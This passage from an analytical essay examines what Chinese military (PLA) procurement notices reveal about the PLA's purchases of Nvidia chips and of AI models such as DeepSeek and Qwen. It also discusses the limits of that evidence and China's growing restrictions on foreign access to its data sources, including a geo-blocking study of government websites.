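Nvidia says the quantities are trivial. A spokesman told The Wire China that it was silly to say that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". The company also argues, according to Tom's Hardware, that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips. The "few dozen" figure is hard to reconcile with the largest contract in Costello's study, in which NUDT ordered a cluster of 474 computers for 396 million yuan ($55 million). If these contain AI chips, as their inclusion in the study suggests, that order alone exceeds a few dozen. The 100,000 figure applies to training a leading model from scratch. Running a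 finished model takes far fewer chips, and most PLA requests seem to be for that or for simulation.

Costello also overstates the evidence. He told The New York Times, in *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*, that the data show "directly and irrefutably" that American technology is equipping the Chinese military, but the records end with the supplier's agreement to deliver and don't confirm delivery.

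Newer reports suggest demand has moved to later chips. A blacklisted university with close PLA ties bought Nvidia H200 chips in October 2026, according to procurement records in AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

### From DeepSeek to a choice of models

The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of notices in six months that explicitly request tools based on DeepSeek. DeepSeek's models are free to download, so a military unit can run them on its own computers without dealing with the company, and the contracts go to firms that build the models into a product or supply the hardware. Jamestown reports that private companies won most of the contracts, and suggests that they respond faster than state-owned enterprises. It gives no totals, so this finding can't be compared with CSET's figures on value.

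Its figure of around 25,000 notices a day on the platform looks wrong, since CSET's 2020 dataset works out at about 270 a day. Either the platform carries many notices unrelated to military purchases, or someone misread a counter.

The study's main example is 100 Trust, a private company in Shanxi cleared for classified work. It has won defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan for AI hardware, mostly built around Huawei processors. These contracts are good evidence that the PLA buys Chinese computing equipment in quantity, but weaker evidence about DeepSeek.

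PLA researchers have mixed views of DeepSeek's models. In the papers that the Jamestown Foundation cites, some praise the models for running on modest Chinese chips. Researchers at an army artillery academy object that R1 is too large for small drones and that the more compact V3 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. The clearest sign of use comes from outside the notices. In 2025 a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said his team was using DeepSeek for research.

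DeepSeek was far ahead of its Chinese rivals that year. Reuters journalists saw a dozen PLA tenders that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). Newer notices name more models. A November 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China cites these notices, which IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes. In May 2026 the PLA asked for comments on a project to run four families of models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax) on a network with no internet access, where they would help write software and build AI agents. A July notice called for DeepSeek or Qwen to draft medical records and assist with clinical decisions.

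Another notice from July specifies DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network on which personnel practise, and includes "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" among the requirements. McFaul and Bresnick's article on computing power quotes a March 2025 notice from a unit in Anhui that uses the same two phrases. The two notices may belong to one project, so anyone counting DeepSeek purchases should check before treating them as separate.

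### The case for limiting computing power

In that article, published in April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick use the notices to argue that China's access to advanced American chips strengthens the PLA. They describe an indirect route, in which a civilian lab such as DeepSeek trains a model on American-designed chips and the PLA then adopts the model, and a direct route, in which the PLA obtains the chips itself. They say they have found hundreds of RFPs for American-designed AI hardware from 2023 to 2026.

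In an RFP from May 2025 that combines the two routes, a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen H100s to run a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model for research on electromagnetic and infrared characterization, which describes how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. This request is the best answer to Nvidia's point about quantity, because sixteen chips are far fewer than a commercial data centre uses but were enough for the laboratory's purpose.

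Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, objected that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, for security reasons, and doesn't need them. The notices show that some units do want them. But Huang's view has some support, since many notices require domestic technology, as McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge, and 100 Trust's sales show that Chinese alternatives have a market. The quality of those alternatives is disputed. Nvidia says China has more than enough domestic chips for all its military needs. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found in November 2026 that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trail American chips, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

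The indirect route matters more for policy because it would justify limits on sales to civilian companies, but the notices are weaker evidence for it. They show that the PLA wants DeepSeek's models, but not whether those models would be much worse without American chips. The Wire China cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that over 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware, so the dependence was real in those years. But several of the tasks in the RFPs, such as translation, document drafting and comparing images, may not need the best model available. The PLA can also keep using any model it has already downloaded, so tighter limits would mostly affect future models.

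*Silicon Twist*, the earlier CSET study of chips, warned that an embargo on AI chips could damage American economic and security interests. CSET recommended collecting more open-source intelligence and basing new controls on high-end chips. McFaul and Bresnick accept that restrictions may carry costs for industry but consider inaction far riskier. The notices contain no information on what the controls cost American companies, so they cannot settle the disagreement.

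## What do the notices leave out, and who can still read them?

In CSET's 2020 sample, 16,294 of the 66,207 notices (25 per cent) were confidential or secret, so researchers could count them but not read them. Based on Fedasiuk and colleagues' totals, these made up about 13 per cent of award notices and about 30 per cent of all other notices. Buyers may often announce classified tenders without announcing the winners. If so, studies of awards miss more classified work than the classification grades on award notices indicate.

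Other purchases, probably including the largest programmes, do not appear in the notices at all. Any total taken from the notices is therefore too low by an unknown amount. The purchases that do appear are also likely to be smaller and less sensitive than the rest.

Public notices probably also exaggerate the share of private companies among suppliers, because state arms groups can get the licence for classified work more easily than a small start-up can. Private companies' own unpublished contracts may partly offset this. McFaul and colleagues point out that a company that wins a public bid can go on to get invitation-only or sole-source contracts that outsiders never see. Their source is a Chinese blog post on how to become a military supplier, which gives no indication of the amounts.

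Some sensitive subjects still appear in public notices. Probasco and colleagues found open requests concerning orbital warfare and offensive cyber operations. In one RFP, the PLA seeks AI to stress-test encryption methods, apparently including MISTY1, a cipher that Japan's government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages as well as new ones. A public notice on such a subject is good evidence that the PLA is interested in it, though readers can infer almost nothing from the absence of one.

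### Errors that run both ways

Researchers also disagree about which notices involve AI. Datenna treats the security of buildings and bases, including "smart" facilities and perimeter defence, as one of the main themes of the PLA's AI buying. McFaul and colleagues count some title words against a notice, including "building automation system", "smart campus" and "intelligent equipment". They also leave out medical systems, so they would not count a request for DeepSeek to draft medical records.

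As in the 2020 sample, vague titles lower the count, while generous definitions raise it. Probasco and colleagues say that requests for network maintenance seldom mention AI, although most ask for big-data collection and analysis. They chose to include cyber projects when in doubt.

RFPs and award notices don't show whether a system was delivered or used, and Probasco and colleagues have no information on how the systems perform in tests or operations. Anyone who reads the RFPs as a list of capabilities will overestimate the PLA. Readers can also underestimate it, because a unit whose own engineers write its software has no need to advertise for it.

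Many notices identify the buyer only by a unit number or the word 某 ("a certain"), so hospitals and universities that publish under their own names are easier to study than combat units. The notices name suppliers, but who owns them may not be obvious. iFlytek Digital, for example, was a subsidiary of the AI company iFlytek until 2021, when iFlytek reportedly sold its shares to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were iFlytek executives. iFlytek has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but McFaul and colleagues class iFlytek Digital as nontraditional because it reports no state ownership. Such errors make the PLA's suppliers look more private than they are.

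McFaul and colleagues are also missing some awards from January to April 2023, and don't explain why. A chart of the full two years therefore exaggerates growth, because it shows fewer awards in the early months than were made. CSET avoids this problem by comparing May to December in each year, but two eight-month periods are too little data to distinguish a trend from one busy year. The gap may also have changed the list of leading suppliers. A company with only two contracts would be left out of the 338 repeat winners if one of them was among the missing awards.

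Missing prices are a smaller problem. More than a quarter of the awards list no price, with the proportion ranging from 36 per cent for research institutions to 22 per cent for nontraditional vendors and 21 per cent for state-owned enterprises. If the unpriced contracts in each group cost the same on average as the priced ones, the state-owned enterprises' share of the money falls from 63 to 61 per cent. They would still have the largest share even if that assumption were off by a fairly large amount.

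Researchers can therefore still use the notices to find examples of who sells to the PLA and what its units ask for, but not to work out what share of the PLA's buying each accounts for. They cannot estimate total spending either, because the hidden purchases are probably large and unlike the visible ones. The notices also cannot show what AI the PLA has in service, however many of them researchers collect.

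### Is the Network closed to foreigners?

There appears to be no published test of whether weain.mil.cn blocks visitors from abroad, and no press report that it does. Public evidence about the site is thin and mostly old. An American outlet failed to open it in January 2015, and The Washington Times quoted a notice from it in September 2018. The site has had registered users since its launch, but that doesn't show whether readers must now log in to see ordinary public notices.

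The nearest thing to evidence that notices have been removed is a February 2026 statement by Probasco and colleagues that their RFPs from 2023 and 2024 were "no longer accessible online". They do not name the source of the RFPs, or say when the documents disappeared or whether Chinese readers have lost access too. Somebody may have removed the documents because they were sensitive, or as part of a routine clearing of old pages, since a tender is of little use after its deadline.

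Foreign researchers could still obtain some PLA notices in 2026. McFaul and Bresnick quote one from March 2025, and the two House committees that reported in November 2026 cite notices from May and July of that year. They may have read these notices on other sites or in commercial copies.

### The closures of 2022 and 2023

The well-documented restrictions apply to other databases. Wind, China's largest provider of financial data, told customers at the end of 2022 that it would limit what offshore users could see. IAPP's *Leading Chinese financial data provider restricts offshore access*, which summarizes a Reuters report, says this followed a request from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and new data rules that took effect in September 2022. By May 2023, users outside the mainland had also lost access to the company registries Qichacha and TianYanCha, according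 to BNN Bloomberg (2023). However, more than ten overseas users of Wind told Bloomberg that they could still reach everything except its company registry.

In March 2023, foreign universities and think tanks lost some of their access to CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic journals. CSET was among them, as its director of external affairs confirmed in CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data*.

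In May 2023, The Wall Street Journal connected these events to research on the PLA, in a report that *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime* (Schneider and Zhang, 2023) quotes at length. Unnamed people who had consulted with Chinese authorities said that in March the regulator had told data providers to restrict overseas access to information including company registrations, patents and procurement documents. Research by American think tanks had alarmed senior officials. It included *Silicon Twist*, CSET's study of chips, and 2019 testimony by a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) who had catalogued the PLA's work on AI.

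The account is plausible, but the think tanks can't be the whole explanation, since Wind's restrictions also followed general rules on data. The reported order was addressed to companies that supply data, so it does not show that the PLA closed its own sites. The order is also a poor explanation for the awards missing from CSET's data, because that gap begins two months before the order and ends a month after it.

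The loss of the company registries may matter more to this research than the loss of CNKI. An award notice gives a supplier's name, but a researcher needs a registry to find out who owns the company, when it was founded and what else it controls. Without one, the researcher has to rely on what the company writes about itself.

CSET researchers argued in Time that the closure would hurt China, because careful analysts would lose their evidence and alarmists would carry on without it. CNAS's *Chinese Data Restrictions Undermine US-China Stability* (2023) also warned of miscalculation. Dakota Cary, a former CSET analyst, called the restrictions "reckless" in BNN Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says*. These critics' work depends on the data, which doesn't make them wrong. But good access doesn't guarantee restrained analysis, since the claim that the PLA spends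 as much on AI as the American military dates from 2021, before these closures.

### Other military sources

Other military sources have also become harder to use. In February 2025, China's internet regulator released rules that ban publishing defence-industry secrets and undisclosed military information online. Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, reports early signs of a chilling effect, and says that foreign readers had lost access to the air force and navy newspapers some years earlier. Exovera's *PLA Service and Theater Command Articles Published in January 2025* (2025) found that links on a PLA news site that had worked before January 2025 no longer did.

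However, *China's Army in 2025* (Allen 2026), from the same Exovera project, presents an exceptionally large collection of Chinese material on the ground forces from that year. Morris deals mostly with doctrine and Allen mostly with news, so neither can establish what has happened to procurement notices, but together they show that one kind of source can become scarce while another remains plentiful.

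### A test of 13,508 websites

Geo-blocking means refusing access to a website based on the country of the visitor's internet address. The most thorough measurement of it on Chinese government sites is in Brussee's *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (2026). In November 2025, Brussee tried to open all 13,508 websites in the official register through home internet connections in 14 places, including Shanghai as the baseline. Each site got three attempts of 15 seconds.

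From Shanghai, 91.3 per cent of the sites opened normally, compared with 66.4 per cent from Hong Kong, 64.9 per cent from Taiwan and less than 50 per cent from anywhere else. Most of the failures do not look deliberate.

| What happens to a foreign request | Share of sites | Likely cause |
|---|---:|---|
| It times out | 38–40% | Mostly poor connections inside China |
| The server refuses it | 5–7% | Deliberate block |
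| The site's address cannot be looked up from abroad | 2–3% | Deliberate block |
| An intermediary network turns it away | Under 1% | Deliberate block, hard to detect |

Brussee traced one request that timed out. It reached China quickly and passed between Huizhou, Beijing and Taiyuan, but never got to its destination in Shaanxi. Time-outs were most common far from the country's main internet gateways. Government inspectors require sites to load within 15 seconds but don't test them from abroad, so local officials have little reason to improve foreign connections. Brussee could not rule out that China's censorship system adds to the delay by inspecting traffic.

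Open blocking affected 8.3 per cent of sites when the request came from the United States. Brussee's headline figure of roughly 10 per cent includes an estimate of the blocks hidden by time-outs. That estimate may be slightly low because it assumes that 5.6 per cent of the timed-out sites would refuse an American visitor. This is the rate for all sites, but the rate was nearer 10 per cent among the sites that requests reached. Using the higher rate would bring the total to about 12 per cent.

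The test almost certainly did not include the Network. The register sorts all 13,508 sites into five categories, from ministries down to counties, and none of the categories is military. The percentages also don't indicate how the Network behaves, because provincial offices and ministries under the State Council, China's cabinet, set up the websites that Brussee tested, while the PLA answers to the Central Military Commission.

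Blocks can also be temporary. Anhui province has consistently blocked foreign web visitors since October 2022, but the national legislature did so for only three days in May 2024, and Jiangxi province blocked its provincial sites in early 2025 and later reopened them. A single visit to the Network, whether it failed or succeeded, would therefore prove little. California Insider's *China's Reverse Firewall*, a weaker source, reports more recent blocks on the Central Party School and several ministries, none of them military.

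An earlier study, published in 2024 by the Berlin think tank MERICS, found that about 26 per cent of a small sample of government sites were unavailable from abroad. Brussee's higher figure doesn't prove that access got worse, because the MERICS sample was unsystematic. MERICS also warned that the sources China leaves open will often be those that serve a political purpose. This is less of a problem with tenders, because a misleading specification would attract the wrong bids.

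### Why hide a harmless notice?

Chinese security officials worry about what foreigners can learn by combining pieces of information that are harmless on their own. Brussee cites a 2018 analysis, published on the state secrets administration's website, that argued big data "blurs the boundaries between confidential and non-confidential data". A 2022 State Council document called for measures to prevent such leaks from government information published online, and regulations in 2024 addressed the same concern.

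The studies of PLA notices suggest that the worry is reasonable. A single request, such as one for a model of ocean temperature, gives away very little, but Probasco and colleagues combined many such requests and concluded that the PLA has trouble finding American submarines. The PLA does the same to others, or at least wants to, as its 2018 request for a database on foreign militaries shows. Recorded Future's *Private Eyes* judges that the PLA almost certainly exploits other countries' openness, and notes that some Chinese observers want better protection against foreign collectors. The United States blocks visitors from mainland China and Hong Kong from various government and military websites.

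Checking each notice before publication can't solve the problem, because the official who approves it doesn't know what a foreign analyst will combine it with. The PLA could publish less, but then it would reach fewer new suppliers. Probasco and colleagues think the need to reach them explains why the requests are so specific. Secrecy would also make it easier for officials to favour a friend's company, which the Network was partly meant to prevent.

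The PLA would lose much less by shutting out foreign readers. Companies with substantial foreign ownership cannot get licences for military production anyway, so a geo-block would exclude few eligible bidders. The PLA could also ask every reader to register with a Chinese telephone number, as some commercial databases do. Brussee suggests that civilian government sites avoid this because their information has to be open to all citizens, but a site for military suppliers has a narrower audience. The PLA therefore has a motive and the means to close the Network to foreigners, but that is not evidence that it has done so.

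### Working from stored copies

Researchers who saved notices can keep using them after the originals disappear, as CSET does with its RFPs. Others buy access to commercial collections, such as Datenna's more than 850,000 records. Datenna focuses on American government clients, according to Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023), and private copies become more valuable as public sources close.

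These collections are difficult to compare. Datenna's averages roughly 150,000 records a year, while CSET's 2020 sample implies about 98,000. Datenna may cover more websites, the PLA may have published more after 2020, or the two may count amendments differently. If the number of records in such a database rises, the PLA may have bought more, or the company may have begun collecting from another site.

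The bigger problem is that outsiders can no longer repeat the work. CSET published the text of its 2020 AI awards, whereas Probasco and colleagues omit citations to individual RFPs and invite readers with questions to contact them. Costello's full study of chip purchases and Exovera's list of sources are available only on request. This caution is understandable, since publicity may have helped to close other databases. But without the sources, readers can check a study's arithmetic but not whether a given server was really for AI.

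Morris wants the American government to resume publishing translations of foreign military material, perhaps through the Library of Congress. The proposal is mainly about doctrine, news and textbooks. A similar public archive of procurement notices would let a second team test CSET's and Datenna's counts, but it would also show Beijing what foreigners had collected.
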